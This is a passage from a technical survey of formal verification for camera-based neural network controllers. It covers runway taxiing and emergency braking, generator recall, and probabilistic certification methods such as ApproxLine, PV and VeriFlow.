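Katz and colleagues proved the first property by working backwards. They marked the cells that extend beyond the edge of the runway, then repeatedly marked every cell from which the aircraft could move to a marked one, until a pass marked no new cells. An aircraft in an unmarked cell can then only move to unmarked cells so, by induction, it never reaches a marked one, however long it taxis. The computation itself ends after a finite number of passes.

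The proof covers starting positions across the runway if the heading error is small enough. The inconclusive states lie near the edges, with the aircraft's nose pointing outwards. Some are unsafe whatever image the network receives. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9 metres right of the centreline with its nose 20 degrees to the right would cross the 10-metre line. It would steer 15.5 degrees to the left but still move a little over a metre to the right in the first second. In other inconclusive cells, the aircraft may be safe and the analysis too coarse to prove it, but the backward method does not distinguish these cells from the unsafe ones.

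It also doesn't measure how dangerous a marked cell is. Katz and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the aircraft's images, so its chance of leaving the runway from an inconclusive cell could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Settling near the centreline

For the second property, Katz and colleagues worked forwards. They started with all cells within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the runway's direction, then repeatedly computed all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later. The resulting set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so every run of the surrogate system stays inside it from then on.

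The set stays larger than a single point because the latent values may change with every image, which keeps the steering slightly uncertain, and because overapproximation adds to the spread. Later versions took longer to converge. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reproduces a figure from the 2022 journal version in which the set converges after 20 seconds, and the rerun by Cai and colleagues took 22. Cai and colleagues' final set contained 661 cells, about 4% of the grid. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that their own rerun differed slightly from the original because it handled the motion and the steering bounds differently. The exact convergence time therefore depends partly on the implementation, but the aircraft settles near the centre in all these versions.

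Convergence doesn't imply that the aircraft stayed on the runway throughout. The starting set includes an aircraft at the right-hand edge with its nose 10 degrees to the right. With perfect estimates it would steer 11.8 degrees to the left but still run about 35 centimetres over the edge before turning back. In the surrogate system, it continues to receive runway images there and returns to the centre, whereas a real aircraft might have a wheel in the grass. Convergence and staying on the runway are both guaranteed only for starting states that also pass the backward analysis.

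### The choice of one image per second

Both proofs assume that the controller updates its steering exactly once per second. More frequent updates normally improve control, but they make this kind of proof harder. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues applied a modified version of the method at several rates and measured the share of cells it could verify as safe:

| Updates per second | Cells verified |
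|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

The drop to zero is a failure of the analysis, not the controller. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft rolls 5 centimetres and moves sideways by only a fraction of that. Cells are about 17 centimetres wide, so an aircraft near the right-hand border of its cell may cross into the next one. The method doesn't record where in that cell the aircraft arrives, so the next step must also include an aircraft near that cell's right-hand border. At a hundred steps per second, the computed set spreads across the whole runway faster than any aircraft could move.

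ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also developed a method for a controller that updates continuously, which verified 84% of cells. The method approximates the network in each cell by a linear formula plus an error margin. When they tried to confirm these margins with two verifiers, the verifiers could neither prove nor refute the margins for around 80% of cells, and refuted them for a few of the others. The percentages are useful for comparing update rates, but they don't carry as strong a guarantee as the original result.

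### Why the latent box is smaller than the training range

Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1 but verified the aircraft only for values between −0.8 and 0.8. They narrowed the range because generators tend to produce their least realistic images at its extremes, and a single bizarre image can make a worst-case proof fail. The result therefore depends on images that look more like the runway.

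The cut may also remove realistic images, since the images near the edge of the box are not necessarily all unrealistic. An unusually dark patch of tarmac, for example, may be rare in the training images but real, and the generator may produce it at a latent value of 0.9. The guarantee would then no longer cover it. If latent values are spread evenly over the original box, the smaller box contains 64% of them, since both variables have to fall within the limits.

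There is no natural point at which to stop shrinking the box of latent values. A box of ±0.5 would be easier to verify than one of ±0.8. Verification would be easiest with both latent variables fixed at zero, because the generator would then produce a single image for each state, but the proof would cover almost none of the images a camera records. A proof for a small box is therefore convincing only if someone has checked how many real images that box can reproduce.

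### Measuring what the generator leaves out

A generator can produce images that the camera never would, and it can fail to produce images that the camera would. The first error makes the proof harder but not unsound, because the controller has to cope with more images than it will meet in practice. The second error means the proof doesn't cover some real images, so Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of real images that the generator can reproduce.

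Ideally, every image o that the camera can deliver in state s would be equal to g(s, z) for some latent value z in the box Z. In that case the camera could never show the controller anything outside the proof. But exact equality is too much to ask. For a fixed state, two latent variables trace out a two-dimensional surface in a space with 128 dimensions, and a little noise in a single pixel is usually enough to move a real image off that surface. The practical question is how far each real image lies from the nearest generated one. For the training image oᵢ with recorded state sᵢ, that distance is

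dᵢ = min over z in Z of ‖oᵢ − g(sᵢ, z)‖

where the bars stand for the distance between two images, computed from the differences between their pixels. The generator must use the recorded state, because a perfect copy of the image from the wrong position would be of no use. For a chosen threshold ε, recall is then

recall(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ ≤ ε) / (number of images)

Searching the box for the nearest image is manageable because there are only two latent variables. Katz plots recall against ε for thresholds from 0 to 2.5 and uses the curve to compare the generator with an earlier version. The metric works well for this comparison, because if one generator's curve is higher throughout, that generator comes within ε of more of the images at every threshold.

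The recall test is much weaker evidence that a safety proof carries over to the camera. It uses the same images the DCGAN was trained on, so high recall may partly reflect memorization. Images held back from training would give a fairer test, and images from another runway or season would show how far the guarantee extends beyond the original 200 metres.

The threshold is also arbitrary. Recall reaches 100% for any generator if ε is large enough, and the proof doesn't supply a value for ε because it covers only the exact images the generator can produce. Even at a well-chosen threshold, recall is an average, so it doesn't show whether the unmatched images are concentrated in one place. At 95% recall, for example, 500 of the 10,000 images would have no close match. If the images are spread evenly along the runway, those 500 could all come from a single 10-metre section with heavy skid marks.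 An aircraft at taxiing speed would take two consecutive images there, and the proof would cover neither.

Pixel distance is the most serious weakness, because the controller may react strongly to a small difference. Julian and colleagues demonstrated this on their version of the controller by combining a verifier with a search for sequences of image disturbances that would steer the aircraft off the runway. Changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, steered it off after 26 images. The Euclidean distance between each altered image and its original was at most 0.028 × √128, or about 0.32. If the recall curve uses the same scale and kind of distance, 0.32 is near its lower end, and a threshold of 0.5 would treat the altered images as adequate copies of the originals.

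The effect of a disturbance depended on its direction as well as its size. With changes limited to 0.035 per pixel, disturbances chosen by the search drove the aircraft off the runway, while applying the most disruptive of 5,000 random disturbances at each step never moved it more than 5 metres from the centreline. The chosen disturbances darkened the lines at the runway's edges and took the aircraft across the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the sequence from other points along the runway, the aircraft left the runway only where it crossed in such a gap. The state leaves out distance along the runway, so a generator that rarely drew gaps would underrepresent the images that most easily mislead the controller.

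A generator's errors can be systematic, though they aren't deliberate attacks and may do as little harm as the random disturbances did. If the small network blurs the edge lines in every image, for example, verification on those images doesn't cover how the controller responds to sharp lines. Pixel distance doesn't distinguish this kind of error from harmless noise of the same size.

One way to close the gap between generated and real images would be to extend the proof to every image within ε of a generated one. The verifier would then have to allow for a separate change in each of the 128 pixels, which would bring back the high-dimensional input that the generator was meant to remove. A check that takes less computation is possible because the proof uses the images only to find the range of steering angles in each cell. Engineers could run the controller on real images not used in training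 and count how often its steering angle falls inside the verified range for the cell. The proof covers a real image at that step if the angle is inside the range and misses it otherwise, regardless of how closely the generator can reproduce the image.

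## Face images: computing probabilities over a generator's outputs

The taxiing proof assigned no probabilities to images, but a generator makes it possible to do so. A distribution over the generator's latent variables determines a distribution over images, and therefore the probability that an image leads to the right output. Sampling can estimate this probability. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on it.

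The example in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) is a network that recognises attributes such as baldness in photographs of faces; it involves no vehicle or closed loop. The probability is taken over positions on a line between two points in a generator's latent space. The tool is called ApproxLine in the preprint and GenProve in the published version.

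### A line between two faces

The generator is the decoder from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a photograph into 32 or 64 latent values, and the decoder turns latent values back into a 64-by-64-pixel image. Unlike the image generator used for controllers, the decoder takes no state as input.

Suppose e₁ is the encoding of a photograph and e₂ the encoding of its mirror image. The points between them are

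e = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α between 0 and 1

As α increases, the decoded face gradually turns from one side to the other. Turning the head doesn't change whether a person is bald, so the attribute detector's output should be the same all along the line. If α is drawn uniformly, the probability that the output matches the one at e₁ is the fraction of the line's length on which it does.

Most verifiers can't prove anything useful about such a line. They enclose the possible values at each layer in a convex shape, and a convex shape that contains two images also contains their average. Averaging a face looking left and a face looking right gives a double exposure that the decoder would never produce, but the verifier still has to account for it. Mirman and colleagues tested DeepZono, which uses the same kind of zonotope as the taxiing analysis, on smaller networks for handwritten digits. It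 proved nothing for any of 100 pairs of images. Katz and colleagues had more success with zonotopes partly because they could keep splitting their inputs into smaller sets.

### Following the pieces through the network

ApproxLine avoids the problem by tracking the line itself. Multiplication and addition keep a straight line straight. A ReLU bends it wherever one of its inputs crosses zero, so the algorithm cuts the line at those points and follows each straight piece separately. Each piece gets probability in proportion to its length before the ReLU.

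Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that outputs "images" of only two pixels, a and b. The line has already become a chain of four segments with corners at (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The segments have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU now replaces negative values with 0. The opening segment crosses a = 0 at its midpoint, (0, 2.5), so it breaks into two pieces of probability 0.1 each, and the same happens to the third segment at (0, 4). Six pieces come out:

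| Piece after the ReLU | Probability |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

In a deep network the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the computer runs out of memory. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box. Here it merges the top five rows into the box with a between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 4.5, and gives the box their total probability, 0.6. Two corner points replace six endpoints, but the information about where in the box the 0.6 lies is lost.

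The last layer computes a score of 0.5a + 0.5b for class 1 and a − 0.25b for class 2, and the higher score wins. Everywhere in the box, the score for class 1 is at least 1 and the score for class 2 is at most 0.5, so all of the 0.6 belongs to class 1. On the remaining segment, the score for class 1 stays at 2.75 while the score for class 2 rises from −0.125 to 3. Class 2 takes the lead after 2.875/3.125 of the length, or 92%. The probability of class 1 is therefore

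0.6 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.968

This result is exact, because the box happened to fall entirely within one class. Had the algorithm put the last segment in a box as well, that box would have contained points of both classes. Its 0.4 could then lie on either side, and all the algorithm could prove is that the probability is between 0.6 and 1. With everything in a single box, the bounds would be 0 and 1. In general,

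lower bound = e + total probability of the boxes entirely inside the desired set

upper bound = e + total probability of the boxes that overlap the desired set

where e is the probability on the pieces that are still line segments, which the algorithm can work out exactly.

The tightness of the bounds depends on which pieces ApproxLine merges into boxes. It merges only the shorter pieces, and only before convolutional layers in chains with more than 1,000 endpoints. If the graphics card still runs out of memory, the algorithm restarts with a coarser setting.

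### Results on photographs

The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person with the same attributes, ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took less than 30 seconds to compute.

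The alternatives did much worse, though the test rules account for part of the difference. Any method that took longer than 60 seconds or ran out of memory received bounds of 0 and 1. The exact method, which follows every piece, often exhausted the graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory. Sampling often ran out of time because it had to produce bounds 0.002 wide at 99.99% confidence, which takes roughly 700,000 decoded images if the true share is 95%. On the digit networks, where memory wasn't a problem, the exact method finished every pair but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

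Mirman and colleagues then used the turning head to compare four autoencoders on one photograph. Even with the worst autoencoder, the detector's answer provably stayed the same along the whole line for 32 of the 40 attributes. The attributes that failed did so because the detector's answer changed somewhere along the line, not because the bounds were too loose. Each computation took less than 50 seconds, and the upper and lower bounds were within 0.000003 of each other.

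Another test added a moustache to a single face by moving its encoding in the latent-space direction that corresponds to having one, computed from 80,000 training photographs. Thirty of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", were provably unaffected. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line from the original encoding to the shifted one, whereas a worst-case verifier could only have reported that this attribute fails.

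These statements are very precise, but they cover very few images. A line has no volume in a 64-dimensional space, so a random draw from the whole latent space would almost never land on it, and 83.5% of the line doesn't mean 83.5% of faces with moustaches. Drawing α uniformly is also a choice, because equal steps in latent space may not match how often people turn their heads by a given angle. It can also be unclear which network is at fault. If the decoder adds stubble along with the moustache, the detector is right to change its answer about the beard. Mirman and colleagues suggest using a trusted generator to check the detector, or a trusted detector to check the generator. If neither is trusted, the probability measures only how well the two agree.

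The later paper *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) also moves through a generator's latent space. It describes many kinds of visible change as directions in that space and certifies classifiers against them. Directions alone are not enough for verifying a controller, because the runway generator's latent variables fill a two-dimensional box and the aircraft may encounter any combination of them.

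### Splitting the latent box

For a whole box, a verifier can split the box and add up probabilities, much like the branch-and-bound search for the largest steering angle but with a sum in place of an extreme value. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) developed a fast version, PV, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

Suppose the aircraft is in a fixed state near the edge of the runway and both latent variables are uniform. This example uses invented numbers to bound the probability that the controller steers back towards the centre. The verifier can't decide the whole box, so the bounds start at 0 and 1. The algorithm cuts the box in half, and the verifier proves that every image from the left half makes the controller steer back, which raises the lower bound to 0.5. The right half is undecided, so the algorithm halves it, and the verifier proves one of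 the two quarters safe, which raises the lower bound to 0.75. Halving the remaining quarter adds a safe eighth, for 0.875. The algorithm then halves the last eighth. The verifier proves that one of these sixteenths always makes the controller steer outwards, which lowers the upper bound to 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, but it can't decide the other. The true probability is therefore between 0.875 and 0.9375.

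The bounds hold at every stage because the lower bound counts only parts that the verifier has proved safe, and the upper bound excludes only parts that it has proved unsafe. An engineer can therefore stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough. PV works next on the undecided parts with the most probability, since deciding those would tighten the bounds most, and it processes many parts at once. Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions, the main one being that the network's output has zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Their implementation ignores rounding errors, which a strict proof would have to account for.

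The latent distribution doesn't have to be uniform. PV only needs a formula for the probability of a box. For independent Gaussian variables, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. If the variables are correlated, a linear layer in front of the network can produce them from independent ones.

Boetius and colleagues tested PV on an old desktop computer without a graphics card:

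| Problem | Inputs | Network | PV | Earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of small classifiers | 2 to 3 | 1 or 2 neurons | median 4 s | median 44 s (FairSquare) |
| Robustness of ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 neurons | mean 21 s | mean 33 min (SpaceScanner) |
| Fairness of income predictions | 1 to 8 | up to 10,000 neurons | 7 of 8 solved within an hour | none |

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The SpaceScanner time comes from its developers, who used a more powerful computer, so the comparison understates PV's advantage. The FairSquare medians include only the problems that both tools solved, and PV solved four more within the 15-minute limit.

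The number of inputs matters more here than the number of neurons. Halving every dimension of a box once gives 4 parts with 2 latent variables, about 4 billion with 32, and about 18 billion billion with 64. PV avoids splitting dimensions that make little difference, but the general problem is #P-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case quickly. Splitting therefore suits the runway generator, with its two latent variables, much better than the face decoder. ApproxLine can handle 64 latent dimensions because it explores only one direction through them.

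### Generators with a known density

Both methods take the latent distribution as given. A generative adversarial network turns samples from that distribution into images but provides no direct way to tell how likely a particular image is. Katz and colleagues, for example, couldn't check whether the images they removed by trimming the latent box were the least likely ones.

A flow model can answer this. It is a network F that can run backwards, so that each image comes from exactly one latent point. For an image x = F(z), the density is

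density of x = density of z / |det J(z)|

The determinant det J(z) measures how much F stretches or compresses space around z. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) restrict the network's layers so that the determinant is the same for every z. One kind of layer leaves half of the values unchanged and adds a function of them to the other half. Because this only shifts the second half, it preserves volume, and subtracting the same function reverses it. When the determinant is constant, the most likely latent points always produce the most likely images.

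This makes it easy to specify the most likely 95% of images. VeriFlow can draw its latent variables from a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on the sum of their absolute values. With two variables and the standard scale, the set |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ r has probability

1 − (1 + r)e^(−r)

which is 95% at r = 4.74. The set is a diamond with straight sides, so a verifier can use it as an input set. If the verifier proves that the controller acts correctly on every image from the diamond, then the probability of a correct action is at least 95%, and any failures are confined to the least likely 5% of images. The proof is a worst-case guarantee over the diamond, and the probability comes entirely from the diamond's size.

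Because a flow must be able to run backwards, it needs as many latent variables as the image has pixels. For the runway camera that would be 128 instead of two. But every possible image corresponds to some latent point, so no real image lies completely outside the model, although the model may assign it far too little probability.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested their approach on handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. They trained a separate flow for each digit and searched for images that a classifier would label with low confidence. Without the flow, the verifier returned noise. When they restricted the search to the most likely 1% of images, the verifier returned pictures that resembled sevens and eights, which are much more useful for improving the classifier.

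Proving that a classifier is correct was harder. The zonotope verifier can't represent the diamond exactly, so the proofs covered only part of the 1% set. On that part, the verifiers ERAN and Marabou finished in seconds for classifiers of up to 15 layers. On a larger input set, Marabou reached its 200-second limit, while ERAN finished in 20 milliseconds. These run times are encouraging, but a proof over part of a set with probability 1% can't by itself give a lower bound above 1%. A safety case would need a proof over nearly the whole distribution, including the unusual images on which a classifier is most likely to fail.

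### From one image to ten steps

The three methods give probabilities for a single output. To get a probability for the closed loop, an engineer would have to compute such bounds in every cell of the state space and then propagate them through time.

The algorithm should add up probability over the latent variables only, and the verifier should cover the entire cell each time, because averaging over positions in a cell could understate the risk, as in the collision avoidance analysis. A part of the latent box counts as safe if the controller acts correctly for every latent value in that part and every state in the cell. The total probability of the safe parts is then a lower bound on the probability that the controller acts correctly at each individual state in the cell. Some parts may remain undecided however finely the algorithm splits the latent box, because a latent value can be safe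 on one side of the cell and unsafe on the other. In that case, the cell needs to be smaller.

For a controller that outputs a steering angle, "action" can mean a range of angles. Each part of the latent box produces such a range, and the dynamics turn it into a set of possible next cells. The latent parts then play the same role as the pilots' random accelerations in the collision avoidance analysis. The same cell-by-cell recursion applies if the latent values are drawn independently at each step.

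A small example with invented numbers has only three cells: the centre of the runway, its edge, and everything off the runway. Suppose the splitting method has given the following bounds for every state in each cell:

- From the centre, the aircraft stays in the centre with probability at least 0.995. Otherwise it moves to the edge.
- From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability at least 0.98. Otherwise it leaves the runway.

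The 0.98 might come from a latent box that the verifier has proved 98% safe and 0.5% unsafe, with 1.5% undecided. The true chance of leaving from the edge is then between 0.5% and 2%, and the calculation has to use 2%.

Let c(k) and e(k) be upper bounds on the probability of leaving within k steps from the centre and from the edge. Both are 0 for k = 0, and

c(k) = 0.995 × c(k − 1) + 0.005 × e(k − 1)

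e(k) = 0.98 × c(k − 1) + 0.02

These equations give every transition to a more dangerous cell its highest permitted probability. This is sound because c(k) ≤ e(k) ≤ 1, so moving probability to a more dangerous cell never lowers the result. With more cells, the algorithm would give each possible next cell its minimum probability, then assign the remainder to the most dangerous cells, up to their limits.

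| Steps | Bound from the centre | Bound from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0201 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0208 |

An aircraft that starts in the centre therefore leaves the runway within ten steps with probability at most about 0.0009. To leave, the aircraft has to move to the edge and then fail to recover, which has a probability of 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, and this can begin at nine points in a ten-step run.

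Worst-case analysis of the same three cells can't rule out a move from the centre to the edge, or from the edge off the runway, so it marks both the centre and the edge as possibly unsafe after two steps.

Because the two probabilities multiply, if finer splitting halved both of them, to 0.0025 and 0.01, the bound would fall to about a quarter, or 0.0002. Longer runs raise the bound. With the original probabilities, it would be about 9.5% after 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at one image per second. This kind of guarantee therefore needs a time limit, unlike the taxiing proof, which holds however long the aircraft rolls.

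A full-size version would also take a lot of computing. The taxiing grid has 16,384 cells, and each would need its own splitting run. At 21 seconds per run, PV's average on ACAS Xu, the whole grid would take about four days on one desktop computer, although the cells are independent and could run in parallel. It could take much longer, because the verifier would have to pass its bounds through the image generator as well as the controller.

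## Emergency braking: verifying larger generators and controllers

The taxiing analysis used 128-pixel images and a small, fully connected generator. An emergency braking system needs a more detailed view of the road, and the larger networks that generate and process such images make a verifier's bounds looser. Cai and colleagues found that the taxiing method couldn't prove any state of such a system safe. They changed how the analysis follows states from one image to the next and proved safety for about a quarter of the state space. Akinwande and colleagues later settled all the cells that were still undecided. Both results are worst-case guarantees and involve no probabilities.

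### The braking benchmark

A car approaches a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance d to that vehicle, in metres, and the car's speed v, in metres per second. A camera delivers a 32-by-32 greyscale image twenty times a second. A convolutional network estimates the distance from the image, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The image generator takes the distance and four latent variables as input. Each latent variable is limited to between −0.01 and 0.01, a narrow range because the generator was trained on latent values with a standard deviation of 1. The generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers.

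Akinwande and colleagues give the dynamics in physical units. Over one step of 0.05 seconds,

d′ = d − 0.05v

v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car is safe if it stops before the distance reaches 0. The grid divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 100 by 100 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second.

With the brake off, the car still slows by 2.53 metres per second every second. It therefore stops within 11.9 seconds from any speed on the grid, so an analysis of that length covers every run until the car stops. In roughly 3,800 of the 10,000 cells, the car would stop in time without braking. Roughly 3,300 other cells contain states from which the car cannot stop in time even with full braking. At 30 metres per second, for example, it needs more than 56 metres to stop. The controller therefore determines the outcome in only about 2,900 cells.

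### Where the taxiing method loses precision

Cai and colleagues trace the overapproximation to two sources. One of them, one-step error, arises within a single round of the loop because the method computes a range of actions for the whole cell but does not track which state goes with which action.

If an aircraft is on the centreline with its nose 2 to 3 degrees to the right and its estimates are perfect, the control law steers left by 0.44 times the heading error, so the steering angle lies between −1.32 and −0.88 degrees. Holding that angle for a second changes the heading by about the same amount, so an aircraft that starts at 2 degrees ends at about 1.12, and one that starts at 3 degrees ends at about 1.68. But the taxiing method adds the highest heading to the highest steering angle and the lowest to the lowest, which gives a range from 0.68 to 2.12 degrees. That range is more than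 twice as wide as the true one because it includes an aircraft that starts at 3 degrees and steers as if it were at 2.

Multi-step error comes from rounding the computed box up to whole grid cells after each step. The same rounding caused the taxiing analysis to fail at 100 updates per second.

Rounding can make a slow car far from the obstacle appear to crash. Suppose the car starts between 59.4 and 60 metres away at up to 0.3 metres per second, with the brake at a tenth of its full force. In one step it slows by 0.15 metres per second, so its speed is at most 0.15. That is still in the lowest row of the grid, so rounding raises the upper limit back to 0.3. The car also moves forward by up to 1.5 centimetres, which takes part of the box into the next column, and rounding adds that whole column. The same happens at every step. The real car stops within a few centimetres, but in the analysis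 it may keep rolling at 0.3 metres per second, advancing by up to 0.6 metres per step, until it hits the obstacle.

### Composition and unrolling

Composition reduces one-step error by making the dynamics part of the network. The verifier then bounds the next state directly, instead of bounding the action and calculating the next state separately. In the heading example, it would bound 0.56 times the heading error, which gives the correct range of 1.12 to 1.68 degrees.

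The simplest way to do this is to add the dynamics as a last layer. This suits the braking system, whose dynamics only multiply and add. It failed for the taxiing aircraft, whose dynamics contain a tangent, which has no finite bound near 90 degrees. The verifier α,β-CROWN starts with rough bounds and tightens them later, but its rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90 degrees, so it returned infinity.

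Cai and colleagues therefore used another verifier, nnenum, for the aircraft. It splits the input set wherever a ReLU's input could be positive or negative. Within each piece, the network only multiplies and adds, so nnenum can record exactly which inputs lead to which outputs. To pass these pieces through the dynamics, the team replaced the sine and tangent with straight-line approximations and added an error interval wide enough to keep the result sound. This method is more precise than bounding the set with a box, but it requires a ReLU network of moderate size.

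Unrolling reduces multi-step error by joining several steps of the control loop into one large network. With two steps unrolled, the network contains the generator, controller and dynamics twice in a row. The verifier computes the states reachable from a starting cell after two steps, and only then rounds them to whole cells. In the slow-car example, two steps reduce the speed by 0.31 metres per second, which is enough to stop the car, so the analysis no longer includes the possibility that it rolls forever.

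Each unrolled step needs its own latent variables because the image may change at every step, so a two-step taxiing network has six inputs and a three-step braking network has 14. The analysis also has to check the intermediate steps. Checking only even-numbered steps would miss an aircraft that leaves the runway after one second and is back on it after two.

### The taxiing system again

To measure the effect of each change, Cai and colleagues reran the taxiing analysis with the same grid and starting set.

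| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells at convergence | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | 22 s |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s |
| Composition with two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 26 s |

The two-step method's final set has 240 cells, 64% fewer than the original method's 661. Cai and colleagues call this a reduction of 175% in their conclusion, but 175% is how much larger the original method's set is than the two-step set. The convergence time in the last row is later because the two-step set kept shrinking for longer. It doesn't mean that the aircraft takes longer to settle, since all three rows describe the same system.

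The extra precision requires long computations. The one-step analysis with composition took 51 hours, and the two-step analysis took 3,955. For this controller and grid, the original method had already shown that the aircraft settles near the centreline, so the tighter set mainly refines that result. The precision matters more when there is less room for error. When the cells were twice as wide and high, only the two-step method could prove that an aircraft starting within 9 metres of the centreline stays on the runway. With a less-trained controller, the original method failed while both improved methods succeeded.

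Cai and colleagues don't explain why the original method took 22 seconds to converge here but only 16 in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The difference may come from how the aircraft's motion between images is modeled. Their rerun divides each second into 20 short steps, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues say that the 2022 journal version, which also converged later, does the same. The 2021 paper doesn't give its time step. If it used a single step of one second, the next position would depend only on the old heading, and uncertainty about the steering would not affect the position until a second later. With 20 short steps, the steering affects both heading and position within the same second, which widens the range of positions and could slow convergence. This would explain why the rerun converged later rather than earlier, but it is a guess.

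### How often the analysis rounds

The braking networks were too large for nnenum and contained units other than ReLUs, so Cai and colleagues added the dynamics as a last layer and used α,β-CROWN. For each cell, they ran simulations to find the range of cells the car reached. They then used the verifier to try to prove that the car couldn't end up outside that range, and widened the range until the proof succeeded.

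Collisions occurred in 3,463 cells in a separate set of 5,000 simulations per cell. With three steps unrolled, the analysis proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 unresolved. With two steps, it proved only 384 safe. With one step, it could not prove any cell safe, not even the roughly 3,800 in which the car does not need to brake.

Cai and colleagues suspected that rounding was the main problem, because the car hardly moves in a twentieth of a second. They tested this by slowing the controller down to 10 and then 5 updates per second, so that each step covered more time. Sorting their results by the time between roundings supports the diagnosis:

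| Time between roundings | Updates per second | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

Two steps at 20 updates per second and one step at 10 give almost the same count, although the control systems and network depths differ. The two results at 0.20 seconds also nearly match. The largest relative jump, from about 390 cells to 2,669, also fits the dynamics. A car with its brake off takes 0.12 seconds to slow by 0.3 metres per second, the height of one row of cells. If the analysis rounds more often than every 0.12 seconds, a car that brakes lightly or not at all never leaves its row.

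Slower control made the car slightly less safe. Simulations found collisions in 3,463 cells at the fastest rate, 3,521 at 10 updates per second and 3,617 at 5. But the number of open cells fell from 3,868 to 740 and then to 348, so choosing the controller with the largest verified region would mean choosing the least safe of the three. A proof for the slower system also doesn't apply to the faster one, because the two respond at different times and follow different paths.

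Cai and colleagues also tested a version with colour images, which have 3,072 pixel values, 24 times as many as the taxiing images. Its networks have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the building block of transformers, which let every part of the image influence every other part. Simulations found 3,517 unsafe cells, the three-step analysis proved 5,707 safe, and 776 remained open. Although these results are much better than those for the grey images, the change of architecture made little difference to the outcome. The paper's appendix lists the colour version at 10 updates per second, and at that rate the smaller networks had 5,739 verified cells and 740 open ones. Computing time rose from 374 hours for the smaller networks to 3,609 for the larger ones.

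### Settling the remaining cells

Akinwande and colleagues went back to the grey images at 20 updates per second and used the generator the earlier team had released. Their procedure handles each cell separately. It first searches for collisions, then tries several kinds of proof in turn, using each one only on what the earlier ones could not prove.

The procedure first tries to falsify each cell. It draws thousands of starting states and latent values, simulates the runs, and repeats any collision in higher-precision arithmetic to rule out a rounding error. This found collisions in 3,464 cells, one more than the earlier simulations found. A single confirmed collision falsifies the whole cell, even if most states in it are safe.

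Forward analysis then follows each remaining cell through time with bounds on distance and speed. A cell passes if the upper bound on speed reaches 0 while the lower bound on distance is still positive. The analysis carries the bounds from step to step without rounding them to whole cells, which avoids the earlier problem with the slow car far from the obstacle. It verified 2,208 cells.

When a cell fails, the procedure tightens the bounds in two ways. One is to adjust the straight lines that enclose each ReLU. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2, any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound. Slope 0 is exact for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. The best slope depends on how later layers use the value, so the procedure searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bounds. The other is refinement, which splits the cell into as many as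 36 smaller ones, or 144 in three difficult cases. The original cell passes only if all of its parts do. Together, these methods verified another 551 cells.

Symbolic analysis, the procedure's version of unrolling, bounds several steps at once to keep the connections between them. Unrolling was key to the 2025 results, but here symbolic analysis verified only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why. Part of the reason may be that unrolling compensated for frequent rounding, which the new forward analysis avoids. The count also understates what unrolling could do by itself, because the procedure counts each cell under the method that completes its proof.

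Backward analysis completes the proof for the largest group of cells, 3,774 in all. It starts from the collision and computes an overapproximation of all the states that could lead to it. The procedure follows a cell forwards for as long as the bounds are useful, then checks whether the states it has reached overlap with this overapproximation. If they don't, the car can't collide later.

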